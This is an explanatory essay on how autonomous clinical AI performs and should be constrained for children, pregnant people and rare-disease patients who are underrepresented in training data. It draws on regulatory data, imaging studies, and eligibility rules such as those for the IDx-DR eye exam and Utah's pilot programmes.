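# How autonomous clinical AI should behave with patients missing from its training

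## Who is missing from the data, and what it means for an AI to act alone

Autonomous clinical AI is software whose output affects a patient's care without a clinician approving it first. In a primary care office, for example, a camera photographs the retina of a person with diabetes, a program checks the photograph for signs of eye disease, and the person goes home with a result that no eye doctor has reviewed. Pilot programmes in Utah allow other systems to renew prescriptions. Most medical AI still works as decision support. It marks a suspicious spot on a scan or suggests a dose, and a clinician decides what to do.

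Developers build both kinds of system from the records of past patients, and some kinds of patient hardly appear in those records. The clearest examples are children, pregnant people and people with rare conditions. For many systems, each of these groups is an absent population, meaning a group with few or no cases in the training data (the cases from which a model learned), the test data (the separate cases on which developers measured its accuracy), or both. A system in use will eventually encounter one of these patients. A clinician using decision support can then ignore the software. An autonomous system will handle the case, refuse it or pass it on, and its designers have to decide which in advance.

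### Where the human check drops out

A routine clinical decision goes roughly like this:

1. Someone judges that the patient belongs in this pathway at all (an adult with diabetes due for an eye exam, a stable patient due for a refill).
2. Someone collects the information, such as an image, a blood result or answers to questions.
3. Someone interprets it.
4. Someone chooses an action: refer, prescribe, reassure.
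5. Someone compares that choice with whatever else they know about the patient, and signs it off.
6. The action takes effect.

In decision support, software does step 3 and perhaps proposes step 4, and a clinician does step 5. In autonomous use, software does steps 3 and 4, and step 5 disappears or becomes a later audit of a few cases. Step 1 is often reduced too, since a receptionist or the patient may start the process.

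Losing step 5 matters most for patients missing from the training data. At that step, a clinician who can see that the patient is seven years old or thirty weeks pregnant may reject an answer meant for someone else. A program that receives only a retinal photograph cannot make that correction, because the photograph does not show whether the patient is pregnant. Clinicians are an imperfect safeguard, and a busy one may accept a bad suggestion, but they have information that the software lacks.

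Whether a clinical AI acts alone depends on how it is used. The same classifier can support a clinician's decision in one clinic and act autonomously in another. Even within one clinic, its autonomy can depend on its output. If it reads an eye exam as positive, the patient goes to a specialist, who looks again, but after a negative result, nobody may look until the next exam is due. When an AI handles prescription renewals, a refusal usually brings in a clinician, while an approval goes straight to the pharmacy. The most worrying errors are therefore false negatives in eye exams and wrongful approvals in prescription renewals.

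Designers have a few substitutes for the missing check. An eligibility rule is a fixed condition, such as an age limit, that determines whether the system may handle a patient. A hard stop is an eligibility rule that ends the system's handling of a case and that the system cannot override. A system can also abstain (decline to give a decision) or defer (pass the decision to a person or another system). Escalation is deferral to a clinician with a stated urgency and a summary of the case. Which of these makes sense depends a good deal on which patients are missing from the training data, and why.

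### Children

Children cannot consent to research until an age that varies between US states, so a parent has to agree for them. Ethics committees also ask for more protection than they do with adults. The market for paediatric products is small, and manufacturers tend to test in adults before they include children. Clinicians try to spare children radiation, so there are fewer X-rays and CT scans to learn from. Building a collection is possible but slow. One research programme, NeoCLIP, gathered some 20,000 chest X-rays of newborns, taken over 16 years.

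The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of AI-enabled medical devices. Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, reviewed all 952 entries as of November 2024. They found an indications statement, the part of the label that describes what the device is for, for 948 of them. Of those statements, 565 (59.6%) do not mention age. Only 42 devices (4.4% of the 952) have a label that specifically covers ages 0 to 17, and most of the 42 also cover adults. Five distinct products are for children alone, the earliest from 2020. Ophthalmology, the field of the autonomous eye exam, has no device with a specific paediatric age range. Most devices on the list are radiology products, many of them image-processing tools, so these figures describe the wider field that autonomous systems come from more than the systems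 themselves.

Another figure in circulation, about 17%, comes from Brewster, Nagy and colleagues (2024), who counted 149 of 876 devices as labelled for children in *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*. Most of the difference seems to come from the treatment of vague labels, which say things like "all ages" or "adult and paediatric patients" but give no numbers. Zapotoczny and colleagues put 102 devices with such labels in a separate category. Adding them to the 42 gives 144, or 15%, which is close to the other figure. The vague labels deserve less trust than the specific ones, because none of the 102 devices has a clinical trial number that would let an outsider check whether any child took part in the validation.

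Even a device labelled for children may have had little or no testing in them. Brewster and colleagues found that 28 of their 149 child-labelled devices had approval documents reporting validation data that included children. Another 22 had validation data from adults only. For the remaining 99, the documents did not show whether children were included. The number tested in children could therefore be well above 28, but clinics and parents cannot find out from the public record.

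The age range covered by "paediatric" also varies. The FDA's device centre uses the word for anyone under 22, its drug centre for ages 0 to 16, and most clinicians for anyone under 18. Zapotoczny and colleagues found 116 devices with indications that reached below age 22, and 74 of these were for people aged 18 and over. A device can therefore meet the device centre's definition of paediatric without being indicated for a ten-year-old. Eligibility rules are better written with an age in years than with the word "paediatric".

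Children are underrepresented in the data before any model is trained. Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, reviewed 180 public imaging datasets. In the 117 that reported enough information on age, children made up 4,558 of 489,743 patients, or about 0.9%. Children account for about 4% of imaging exams across seven US health systems, so their share of patients in the datasets is roughly a quarter of their share of exams.

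The gap between the number of adult and child images varies a lot by image type. The ratio of adult to child images is about 6 to 1 for ultrasound, 47 to 1 for X-rays, around 300 to 1 for MRI and CT, and 2,456 to 1 for photographs of the retina. All of the children's retinal photographs came from a single dataset. The X-ray ratio somewhat understates the gap, since 70% of the children's X-rays came from one collection for estimating bone age, which is little use for building a chest X-ray reader.

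Companies also train on private hospital data that outsiders cannot count, so we cannot use these ratios to determine what went into any particular product. We can learn a lot about research from them, because 37 of the 46 papers that Erdman and colleagues surveyed from a medical imaging conference used public datasets. Some curators make the problem worse by removing patients' ages. Sixteen of the 180 datasets repackaged older ones, and eight of those 16 dropped ages that the older data had included. Without ages, a developer cannot calculate subgroup performance, meaning accuracy, error rates or escalation rates for one group separately, even for the children in the data.

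### Pregnant people

Children are scarce in the data largely because including them is difficult and unprofitable. Regulators and researchers deliberately excluded pregnant people to protect them. Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960. In 1977 the FDA barred all women of childbearing potential from the earliest trials of new drugs, as *Points to Consider on the Use of Medicines in Pregnancy* recounts, and the law still does not require new drugs to be tested in pregnancy.

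US policy has since moved the other way. A 1993 law required clinical trials to include women, and changes under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 made it easier to include pregnant and breastfeeding women. Practice has been slow to follow. The trade publication PharmaVoice attributes this to cultural barriers, researchers' reluctance to expose women to harm, and worry about liability claims.

Trial registries support this. Pharmacy Times' *Study Finds Fewer Than 1% of US Clinical Trials Enroll Pregnant Participants* reports that, of 44,160 randomised trials, 362 (0.8%) included pregnant participants, 33,249 (75%) actively excluded them, and the rest did not specify. The worldwide figure of 4% in *How Machine Learning Can Help Close Evidence Gaps for Drug Safety* uses a looser criterion, counting trials that allowed pregnant women to take part.

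As a result, most medicines reach the market with no human data on pregnancy. In *Evaluation of Drug Labels Following the 2015 Pregnancy and Lactation Labeling Rule*, Byrne, Saucedo and Spong (2020) checked the labels of 290 drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2019. Thirty-one labels (10.7%) had human pregnancy data, and 260 had animal data. Several of the drugs treat conditions that only men have, such as prostate cancer, so coverage is slightly better than these figures suggest. The 2015 labelling rule improved the format of labels but did not substantially increase the data in them. Older drugs as a group are no better covered. About 80% of some 1,800 medicines in TERIS, a US database on drug risks in pregnancy, have limited or no evidence on birth defects, according to WLRN (2025), a Florida public broadcaster.

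Animal studies only partly fill the gap. In the talk *Pregnancy Registries*, Sun (2026), an FDA medical officer giving a personal view, cautions that finding no warning sign in animals does not confirm that a drug is safe in human pregnancy.

Human data arrive after approval, but late, and mostly through registries that follow women who happened to take the drug. Sun reported an average of 11 years, with a range of 6 to 18, between the FDA requiring a study and the label changing. That average comes from an FDA review with 65 completed studies, so it excludes studies that stalled or never recruited enough women. WLRN cites a much longer estimate of 27 years to establish whether a medicine is safe in pregnancy.

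The main attempt to close this gap in trial data is E21, a draft guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and industry agree common rules. *Inclusion of Pregnant and Breastfeeding Individuals in Clinical Trials* (2025) recommends that companies consider including pregnant people in trials of any product that people of childbearing potential are likely to use. It would replace exclusion by default with a case-by-case judgement based on animal results, likely benefit and the stage of pregnancy.

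E21 is still a draft. Public comment in Europe closed in September 2025, and the only final guideline the ICH assembly adopted in June 2026 was on a different subject, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026). A trade notice, *EMA Publishes Comments on ICH E21*, puts the final text no earlier than early 2028. Trials that follow the guideline will take years more, so an AI system that deals with medicines in pregnancy will probably have to rely on today's labels for most of the time it is in use. The FDA issued final guidance in May 2026 on studying drugs in pregnancy after approval, and Jardine and de Bruijn (2026), in *Towards improving the safety of medication use in pregnancy*, suggest that observational studies may be the quickest way to fill the gap in evidence.

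Pregnancy also poses a problem for software because it is temporary and the system may have no record of it. A woman can move from a well-tested group in January to one missing from the training data in March without any change in her file.

### People with rare conditions

The FDA's orphan drug programme treats a condition as rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 people in the United States (*Evidence available and used by the Food and Drug Administration*). Each rare disease affects few people, but by the usual estimates there are more than 6,000 of them, and about 300 million people worldwide live with one.

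Suppose a dataset of 490,000 patients, about the size of the imaging data above, were a random sample of the US population. A disease right at the 200,000 threshold would appear in nearly 300 of them. A disease that affects one person in 100,000 would appear in about five. If a developer set aside a fifth of the data for testing, there would be one test patient with that disease, so the measured accuracy for it would be either 0% or 100%.

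Many patients wait years for the right diagnosis, and until then their records carry a wrong one or none. Some of the few cases in the training data will therefore have the wrong label, and a model fitted to them will reproduce the mistake. Late diagnosis also limits eligibility rules, because an intake form can record a date of birth or a possible pregnancy but not a disease that nobody has diagnosed yet.

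### Absent from training, from testing, or from medicine

"Missing from the data" can mean three different things, and the right behaviour for an autonomous system is different in each.

When a group is missing from the training data, errors become likely because of distribution shift, a difference between the patients a system was built on and those it is used on. Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, reviewed 20 studies in which researchers ran adult tools on children's images without adapting them. Some of these tools were built to find lung nodules (small spots that may be cancer) on adult CT scans. Their sensitivity, the share of real nodules they find, was 68–100% in adults and 26–68% in children. These ranges come from only a few studies, some of which share patients, so they are a poor guide to any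 single product, but sensitivity was clearly lower in children. Erdman and colleagues also found that adult-trained models flagged healthy young children as having enlarged hearts.

This is the most manageable of the three situations because the medical knowledge exists, even if the model lacks it. A paediatric radiologist can read a child's scan, so deferral gets the patient a better decision. Absence from training also does not prove that a system will fail. Two of the 20 studies did not report a drop in performance. A developer who has test cases from the group should measure how well the system performs on them, then open the system to that group, retrain it or write an eligibility rule.

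Without those test cases, nobody knows how often the system is wrong. This applies to the 22 devices labelled for children but validated only on adults, though some of them may work well. That uncertainty might be tolerable in decision support, where a clinician sees each result and can learn when to distrust it. I would not tolerate it in a system acting alone, where a run of errors in one small group could go unnoticed for a long time. Such a system should defer by default until someone has measured its error rate in that group, however confident its outputs look.

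An evidence gap is a lack of medical knowledge about a group, which leaves both clinicians and AI without good data on the right answer. Suppose a woman nine weeks pregnant asks an autonomous system to renew a drug that came out in 2018 and whose label has only animal data on pregnancy. More records of non-pregnant patients would not help the system, and her doctor does not know the answer either. Referring her to her doctor would not supply the missing evidence, but it would give her an examination, a conversation about weighing her illness against an unknown risk, and a person who takes responsibility for the choice.

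Automatically renewing her prescription and merely refusing to renew it are both unsafe. According to the ICH draft, people may stop treatment they need and get sicker, take something harmful without knowing it, or take the wrong dose because pregnancy can change how the body handles a drug. An AI that merely refuses risks the first of these harms, and one that renews automatically risks the other two. There is some evidence that patients already make these decisions on their own. *How Machine Learning Can Help Close Evidence Gaps for Drug Safety* cites an online survey of more than 1,200 women in which 36.5% of those who stopped a medicine in pregnancy, or lowered or missed a dose, did so without input from their health care provider. An online survey is weak evidence for the exact percentage. Still, it seems reasonable for the system to state plainly that good data do not exist, and to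 escalate faster for an epilepsy medicine, which cannot wait two weeks for an appointment, than for an acne cream, which can.

Evidence gaps also make testing harder. When there is no accepted right answer, an evaluator cannot mark the system's decision as correct or incorrect and can only check whether the system recognised the gap and responded sensibly.

An image classifier that saw few children's images in training has little else to go on. A large language model trains on paediatric and obstetric textbooks, dosing guidelines and published case reports of rare diseases, so it may well give a sound answer about a sick toddler even if it has never trained on a toddler's medical record. Its training gap is narrower, and lies more in the messy details of real cases than in textbook facts.

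The testing gap may be wider for large language models. According to Zapotoczny and colleagues, the FDA had authorised no device based on one as of March 2026, so there were no labels to show whether anyone had tested such a device on children. They also point out that these models are harder to evaluate, because their answers vary with the wording of the question and from one run to the next, and because developers update them often. A good result in children may not hold after an update.

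A language model inherits all the gaps in the evidence. *Maternal and Pediatric Precision in Therapeutic Knowledge Portal (MPRINT‐KP)* reports that only about 30% of 220,227 US drug labels contain data on pregnancy, nursing mothers or paediatric use. Labels often have only a stock sentence, such as "safety and effectiveness in pediatric patients have not been established". A model trained on thousands of these labels can write fluently about such a drug even though no study in children supports what it writes.

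## How missing data turns into wrong decisions

An image classifier trained on adults gives an answer for a child's X-ray as readily as for an adult's. It applies what it learned from adults, so its mistakes follow from the ways children differ from adults, and someone who knows those differences can often predict the mistakes. This is also true for pregnancy and rare disease, although the best measurements come from children's scans.

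### A threshold learned from adult bodies

Radiologists judge whether a heart is enlarged partly by the cardiothoracic ratio, the width of the heart on a chest X-ray divided by the width of the chest. Young children have larger hearts relative to their chests than adults do. *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults* (Shin, Son and colleagues, 2022) gives the normal range as below 50% for adults and below 60% for newborns, so a ratio of 55% is a warning sign in a forty-year-old but normal in a newborn.

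Erdman and colleagues tested how adult-trained classifiers cope with this difference. They took four public collections of chest X-rays, almost all of adults, from hospitals in Vietnam, Spain and the United States, and trained a separate neural network on each to recognise enlarged hearts. Such a network produces a probability, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a result counts as positive. The researchers chose the cut-off that gave the highest value of Youden's J on a separate calibration set for each network:

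J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Specificity is the share of people without the condition who test negative. J is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for one that does no better than chance.

They then ran all four networks on X-rays of healthy children aged 0 to 10 from a Vietnamese children's hospital, and of healthy adults whose images they had kept out of training. Because everyone was healthy, every positive was a false positive. Among the adults, false positives showed no consistent pattern with age. Among the children, they became more common as age fell, whichever adult collection the network was trained on. The correlation between age and false positive rate was −0.928, where −1 would be a perfect straight line. The researchers rescaled each network's rates before calculating this figure, so it shows how regular the pattern is but not how many children the networks got wrong.

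The false positive rates in younger children stayed high when Erdman and colleagues tested whether image quality explained them. Hospitals use less radiation on children, which can leave their X-rays with less contrast. The researchers tried to correct for this with histogram matching, which adjusts the brightness levels in one set of images until they are distributed like those in another. All the children came from one hospital, which is a weakness, but a quirk of that hospital would probably affect its ten-year-olds as much as its babies.

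At least one commercial product makes the same mistake. Shin and colleagues ran Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a chest X-ray reader that the Korean company Lunit built for adults, on 2,273 X-rays of patients aged 0 to 18. A radiologist found 20 enlarged hearts among them. The software caught 18 but also flagged about 135 hearts of normal size, so only 12% of its alarms for this condition were correct. One of the false alarms was for a three-month-old boy whose heart-to-chest width ratio was 50%.

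The obvious fix is to change the cut-off. The Lunit product scores each finding from 0 to 100 and treats anything above 15 as positive in adults. Two research groups set new cut-offs for children, one lower and one higher. In a 2024 follow-up that Laborie and colleagues summarise, the Korean team settled on 11 for pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung), 14 for consolidation (lung filled with fluid or pus, as in pneumonia) and 6 for fluid around the lung. Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (*Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, 2025) tested the product on 958 children aged 2 to 14 in Freiburg, Germany, and arrived at 44.5 for all relevant findings taken together.

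The two groups measured different things, and only the Korean one included infants, so their results do not directly contradict each other. But a clinic could not safely use either number. The Freiburg cut-off would have reduced false alarms from 134 to about 58 among the 758 children whose X-rays showed nothing relevant, but it would have raised the number of missed children from 25 to 40 among the 200 whose X-rays did show something. These figures probably make the cut-off look better than it is, because the researchers chose it on the same images they used to score it. The trade might be a good one in decision support, but if the software were acting alone, the 15 extra children would go home with a normal result.

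A new cut-off also cannot recover information the model never extracted from the image. In the Korean follow-up, lowering the cut-off for pneumothorax raised sensitivity in children aged two and under from 50% to only 60%.

Some tools trace an organ before they assess it, so their errors can start with the outline. Laborie and colleagues describe a program that traces the lungs on a chest X-ray. Its outlines overlapped with the reference outlines by 95.4% in adults, 93.8% in children aged 11 to 17, 83.2% in those aged 2 to 10, and 36.8% in those under 2. After its developers adapted it to the shape of children's lungs, the overlap in the under-twos rose to 86%. In most of the review's studies that separated children by age, tools performed worst on the under-twos, so an average over all children can hide the fact that a tool doesn't work for babies.

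### Disease that looks different

A model can also fail because the disease takes a different form in the missing group. The clearest measurements come from a 2023 study by Hardie and colleagues, included in a review by Laborie and colleagues. The study tested two lung-nodule detectors, both trained on adult CT scans, on 59 patients aged 4 to 17 with known or suspected cancer. Radiologists had marked 288 nodules between 3 and 30 mm across. FlyerScan, an older kind of program that relies on image features chosen by engineers, found 83.9% of nodules in adults and 68.4% in children. MONAI, a deep-learning system that learns its own features from examples, found 95.5% in adults and 53.1% in children.

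The researchers attributed the difference to nodule size, which averaged 5.4 mm in the children and 11.0 mm in the adults. A sphere half as wide has an eighth of the volume, so the software has much less image data for each nodule, and a very small nodule is easy to confuse with a blood vessel seen end-on.

A study of a commercial Siemens detector partly supports this explanation. In 30 patients aged 12 to 18, the detector found 39% of nodules on scans with 1 mm slices and 26% on scans with 3 mm slices. When the researchers excluded nodules smaller than the software was designed to find, those figures rose to 68% and 49%. Nodule size therefore accounts for much of the loss, but perhaps not all, since 68% is only the bottom of the range reported in adults. Thirty patients are too few to say how much remains unexplained.

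MONAI detected nodules better than the other program in adults but worse in children. A hospital that chose between them using adult results would have picked the wrong one for its children's ward. Deep-learning models may fit the typical appearance of their training cases more closely than hand-built ones do, but a comparison of two programs is not enough to show that. According to the review *Pediatric pulmonary nodules*, nobody seems to have built a nodule detector from children's scans, so the hospital could not easily buy a better one.

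Scanning children at lower radiation doses may add to the problem, because it makes images noisier and noise hides the smallest features first. Hardie's group later studied 73 patients who had a standard scan and a low-dose scan during the same visit, at 1.77 and 0.32 millisieverts according to AuntMinnie's *Caution needed when using LDCT with CAD systems for kids*. Both detectors were less sensitive on the low-dose scans, and Applied Radiology's *CAD May Decrease Sensitivity of Pediatric Low-Dose Lung CT Scans* reports a greater loss for nodules under 5 mm. Researchers who simulated lower doses for the Siemens detector saw no such effect, but it found only 24–27% of nodules at any dose, so its sensitivity had little room to fall.

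In young children, tuberculosis often shows up as swollen lymph nodes in the middle of the chest, while adults more often have cavities near the top of the lungs. AuntMinnieEurope's *Review highlights opportunities and risks of AI in pediatric imaging* mentions an adult-trained system with sensitivity as low as 19% for tuberculosis on children's chest X-rays. That figure is the bottom of a range, and the article does not give a cause, but a program that has learned to detect cavities would probably do badly on these X-rays.

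These errors are mostly misses, which makes them more dangerous in an autonomous system than the false alarms about enlarged hearts.

### The same finding with another meaning or cost

Software can read a finding correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. During pregnancy, for example, the kidneys filter more blood, so the level of creatinine, a waste product they remove, normally falls. A reading of 1.0 mg/dL is within the usual adult range, but in a pregnant woman it can be a sign of kidney trouble.

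Pregnancy also changes how high blood pressure should be treated. A reading of 165/110 in a non-pregnant adult who feels well usually leads to tablets and a follow-up appointment. At 34 weeks of pregnancy, the same reading is an emergency if it persists for 15 minutes, and obstetricians aim to treat it within an hour because it can lead to a stroke. ACE inhibitors, a common first choice for adults with high blood pressure, can damage a fetus's kidneys. A system trained only on data from non-pregnant adults could record the pressure correctly but act too slowly and choose a harmful drug.

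The thymus, a gland behind the breastbone, is large in infancy and shrinks with age, so a shadow that is normal in a baby might be a tumour in an adult. Shin and colleagues show the X-ray of a healthy four-month-old girl in whom the Lunit software labelled the normal thymus as consolidation and a nodule, with an abnormality score of 88%. They did not count how many errors came from the thymus. Excluding heart enlargement, the software misread about one in four of the 759 children aged two and under, compared with about 3% of the 1,514 older children.

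A vertebra that is slightly shorter at the front than at the back may be mildly fractured in an adult but normal in a growing child. Laborie and colleagues report on a program that measures vertebrae to find fractures. On scans of 420 children, it found only 46% of the mild fractures and wrongly flagged 8% of the vertebrae without one. The researchers explained that the program had trouble telling mild fractures from normal wedging.

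A finding can also mean the same thing in two groups and still call for a different response, because the cost of a mistake differs. Suppose a thyroid nodule has probability *p* of being cancer. Let *B* be the harm of an unnecessary biopsy and *M* the harm of missing a cancer. The expected harm of a biopsy is (1 − *p*) × *B*, and the expected harm of leaving the nodule alone is *p* × *M*. A biopsy is the better choice when

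*p* > *B* / (*B* + *M*)

If missing a cancer would be 9 times as bad for a patient as an unnecessary biopsy, the cut-off for doing a biopsy is a 10% chance of cancer. If it would be 19 times as bad for another patient, that patient's cut-off is 5%. A nodule with a 7% chance of cancer should then be left alone in the first patient and biopsied in the second. A system with perfectly accurate probabilities would still choose wrongly for one of them if it used the other's cut-off.

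*Thyroid Nodules on Ultrasound in Children and Young Adults* (Laborie et al., 2023) reports how an adult-trained model performed on 139 nodules in patients aged 21 and under. The model's sensitivity was about the same as in adults (87.5% against 87%), but its specificity fell from 52% to 36.1%. It caught 49 of the 56 cancers and flagged 53 of the 83 harmless nodules. On average, radiologists looking at the same images caught about 33 cancers and flagged about 17 harmless nodules.

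For an adult, that many false alarms would be a poor result. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers argue that sensitivity should come first in children because even a small or slow cancer has many years to grow or spread. In the study, where 40% of the nodules were cancers, the model flagged a little over two extra harmless nodules for each extra cancer it caught, which seems like a good tradeoff for a child. The share of cancers would probably be much lower in an ordinary clinic, so catching each extra cancer would involve more needless biopsies.

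### Why rare diseases lose to common ones

Rarity causes errors even when a disease looks the same in everyone and the model has learned it well. Suppose a rare disease affects 1 patient in 10,000 and a common one affects 1 in 100. A certain finding is 50 times likelier in the rare disease. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, says that the odds after seeing the finding equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how much likelier the finding is under one disease than the other:

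odds of rare against common = (1/10,000 ÷ 1/100) × 50 = 1/100 × 50 = 1/2

If these are the only two explanations, odds of 1 to 2 give the rare disease one chance in three.

Suppose that out of a million people, 100 have a rare disease and 10,000 have a common one. A finding appears in half of those with the rare disease and 1% of those with the common one, so it is 50 times as common among people with the rare disease. Of the 150 patients with the finding, 50 have the rare disease and 100 have the common one. A system that must give a single answer will be right most often if it always answers "common", but it will then be right for 100 of these patients and wrong for all 50 with the rare disease.

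The arithmetic is correct, and a good doctor would start from the same odds. The harm comes from reducing "one in three" to a single label, because an autonomous system that reports only its top answer stops there without ordering another test. A doctor who thought a serious disease had a one in three chance would order one. If that test gave a second, independent finding that was also 50 times more likely in the rare disease, the odds would rise to 25 to 1, or about 96%.

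The situation is worse if the training data held no cases at all. A random sample of 10,000 patients has a 37% chance of containing nobody with a disease that affects 1 in 10,000. The model then estimates the disease's frequency as zero, and because zero multiplied by any number is still zero, no evidence from the patient can change the answer.

Most classifiers also divide 100% of the probability among a fixed list of answers. If the rare disease is on the list, the common disease gets 67% for those 150 patients. If the rare disease is missing and no other answer fits, the common disease gets 100%, so the gap in the data makes the system more confident. Developers can give an unseen disease a small made-up frequency so that its probability isn't zero, but the model still has no data on how the disease presents. In a language model, the rare answer is more often outweighed by the common one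 than missing.

Agarwal and colleagues show that software with a fixed list of findings can mislabel conditions outside that list. Lunit trained its software on 262,445 adult X-rays to recognise ten kinds of finding, which do not include bone tumours of the rib. A ten-year-old in the Freiburg study had a history of Ewing sarcoma, a rare bone cancer, in the first right rib. The software highlighted the correct area with a score of 73% but labelled it consolidation, fibrosis and nodule. In a four-year-old with a malformed cluster of vessels in the chest wall, it reported consolidation and fluid around the lung. A radiologist would find the highlighted area useful and ignore the label, but a system acting alone on "consolidation" might start treatment for pneumonia.

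Collecting cases from specialist hospitals solves part of this problem, but it can make a model overestimate how common a rare disease is elsewhere. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning, Large Language Models, and Multimodal AI*, reviewed 81 studies of AI for diagnosing rare diseases in children and note that the datasets are often small, unbalanced and concentrated in specialist centres. In a centre where the rare and the common disease are equally frequent, the finding in the example would give odds of 50 to 1 in favour of the rare disease, or a 98% chance. A model trained there and moved to a general clinic would still put the chance near 98% when it was really one in three. Testing at another site is the usual way to catch such an error, but only 21 of the 81 studies did this.

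### Where adult tools transfer well

When Shin and colleagues left out heart enlargement and children aged two and under, the Lunit software's accuracy rose from 87.5% to 96.9%, close to the 97–99% the company reports for adults.

That figure should be read with caution because the researchers decided which ages to leave out after seeing where the errors were. The radiologist who set the correct answers could also see the software's output, which may have made the two agree more often. Most of the X-rays were normal, which makes high accuracy easy to reach. Sensitivity was 86.4%, so the software missed about one in seven of the older children with an abnormal X-ray.

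The Freiburg study avoided the second problem because a radiologist marked the X-rays in a separate session, and also found good transfer. (Lunit is listed among the authors' affiliations, but according to the paper, the company had no part in the study's design or analysis.) In children aged 7 to 14, sensitivity was 86.2% and specificity was 90.3%. In those aged 2 to 6, sensitivity was similar at 88.1%, but specificity was only 74%. For a system that acts alone, it is more useful to know how often a "normal" result is wrong, which was about 1 in 45 for the older children and 1 in 17 for the younger ones. The difference is partly due to how many children in each group were ill.

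The strongest evidence that AI trained on adults can work on children comes from detecting brain bleeds. *Performance of an Adult-Trained AI Algorithm for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, by Joseph Cavallo, Marla Sammer and colleagues, tested a triage tool from the company Aidoc on 1,996 head CT scans of patients aged 6 to 17 from 21 sites. Triage tools flag scans with urgent findings so that radiologists read them first. The tool detected 94.2% of the bleeds, missing 10 of 172, and had a specificity of 94.7%, comparable to its performance in adults. It also found some bleeds that radiologists had missed. Its true detection rate could be slightly lower, because the team re-examined only the scans on which the software and the original report disagreed, so a bleed that both missed would have counted as a correct negative.

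This result makes sense given the causes of error above. A six-year-old's brain is already close to adult size, and fresh blood looks bright on a CT scan at any age. Heart proportions and the size of lung nodules vary more with age. The study did not include children under six, so it provides no evidence about babies.

Medical reasoning of this kind can suggest where a tool might transfer, but the tool still has to be tested there. The 2023 thyroid model lost specificity in young patients, while a different thyroid program, which Laborie and colleagues also cover, scored about as well in 128 children of similar ages as in adults. Any claim that an adult tool works in children should therefore name the product, the finding and the ages tested.

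### Children the software never read

Keeping a tool away from children can also cause harm. Sammer (2022), who chaired the American College of Radiology's working group on AI for children, warned in *AI Was Not Designed for Pediatric Patients* that none of the cleared tools for triage, detection or diagnosis in the College's catalogue was for children, so hospitals that treated all ages were running triage software on adults only.

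That can push children back in the queue. Suppose an adult and a child arrive at the same time, both with a brain bleed. The software flags the adult's scan, which moves to the front. The child's scan stays where it was, and every adult flagged after that moves ahead of it. The child may wait longer than before the hospital bought the software. Cavallo made the same point in an interview for Hall's *Can AI Triage for CT Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhages Have an Impact* (2026). Nobody seems to have measured how long the delays are. The ACR advises hospitals to check whether adult-only triage is affecting how quickly they read children's scans.

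Sammer also described at least two instances in which staff saw no flag on a child's scan and assumed that the software had found nothing wrong, when it had never analysed the scan. Sammer presented these as anecdotes, but the mistake is easy to make because a tool that flags only abnormal scans shows no flag for either a normal scan or one it skipped. A radiologist would still read those children's scans eventually. With an autonomous system there might be no later reading, and a child whose scan the software had not analysed could be sent home as if the result were normal.

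## Eligibility rules that stop or refer a patient

The simplest way to keep an AI from making decisions about patients it shouldn't handle is to check each patient's eligibility before the model runs. An eligibility rule needs a condition (under 18, say), a source for the answer (an identity document, a question, a medical record) and a consequence (block the request, or send it to a clinician). Ordinary code can apply the rule. If the date of birth shows that the patient is 17, the case never reaches the model, so the model's confidence makes no difference.

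Eligibility rules work well for populations missing from the training data because they need no training cases. A developer with no X-rays of babies can still exclude babies, and can test the rule in an afternoon by entering birth dates on either side of the age limit. But a rule excludes everyone in the group, including people the system would have handled correctly, and it fails when the information it depends on is wrong.

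### The first autonomous eye exam

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI in US medicine allowed to make a diagnosis by itself. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, now calls it LumineticsCore. It checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes causes to the retina's small blood vessels. According to *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, a patient with little or no disease should return for another test in 12 months.

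According to a 2018 announcement from the University of Iowa Research Park, the system is for people aged 22 or older who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The FDA's device centre classes patients under 22 as paediatric, and the main trial was in adults, so the age limit most likely marks where the testing stopped rather than any change in the retina at that age. The system may well work in people a few years younger.

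The FDA's announcement, reprinted in the trade publication Drug Discovery and Development, excludes pregnant patients because retinopathy can get worse very quickly during pregnancy, and the system is not intended to evaluate disease that progresses that fast.

Much of the danger comes from the follow-up advice. If a woman with diabetes has the exam at ten weeks of pregnancy and the software correctly finds no disease, she would usually be told to return when her baby is about five months old, with no check during the months when her eyes are most at risk. Because the result was already correct, a more accurate classifier would not change this advice, and she would still need the rule.

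Clinic staff have to enforce an eligibility rule that appears only on the label. If the label excludes pregnant patients, for example, someone has to ask each patient whether she is pregnant. A required field that locks the camera until someone fills it in is harder to forget than a sentence in a manual. US doctors may also use an authorised device outside its label. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* describes a trial of this device in patients younger than its label allows.

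### Devices with no age limit to enforce

IDx-DR's label is unusually specific. US labelling rules do not require a device's indications statement to give an age range, and most of the statements that Zapotoczny and colleagues reviewed do not mention age. A hospital that wants to program an age limit for one of those products cannot take it from the indications statement.

If the label gives no age range, reading it as "all ages" or "adults only" is a guess. The age range of the patients in the manufacturer's test data is a better source for the limit, if the manufacturer will provide it. Even a label that includes children can be a poor guide, because the manufacturer may not have tested any. If the youngest test patient was 18, the rule should stop anyone under 18, even if the label includes them.

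### What the Utah pilots check

In Utah's pilots, the eligibility rules come from contracts with the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates the relevant profession can agree to temporarily suspend enforcement of a state rule while a company tries out a product. In its application form, *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, the office asks which vulnerable groups, such as minors and pregnant or breastfeeding patients, can use the product. The rules in these contracts differ a lot.

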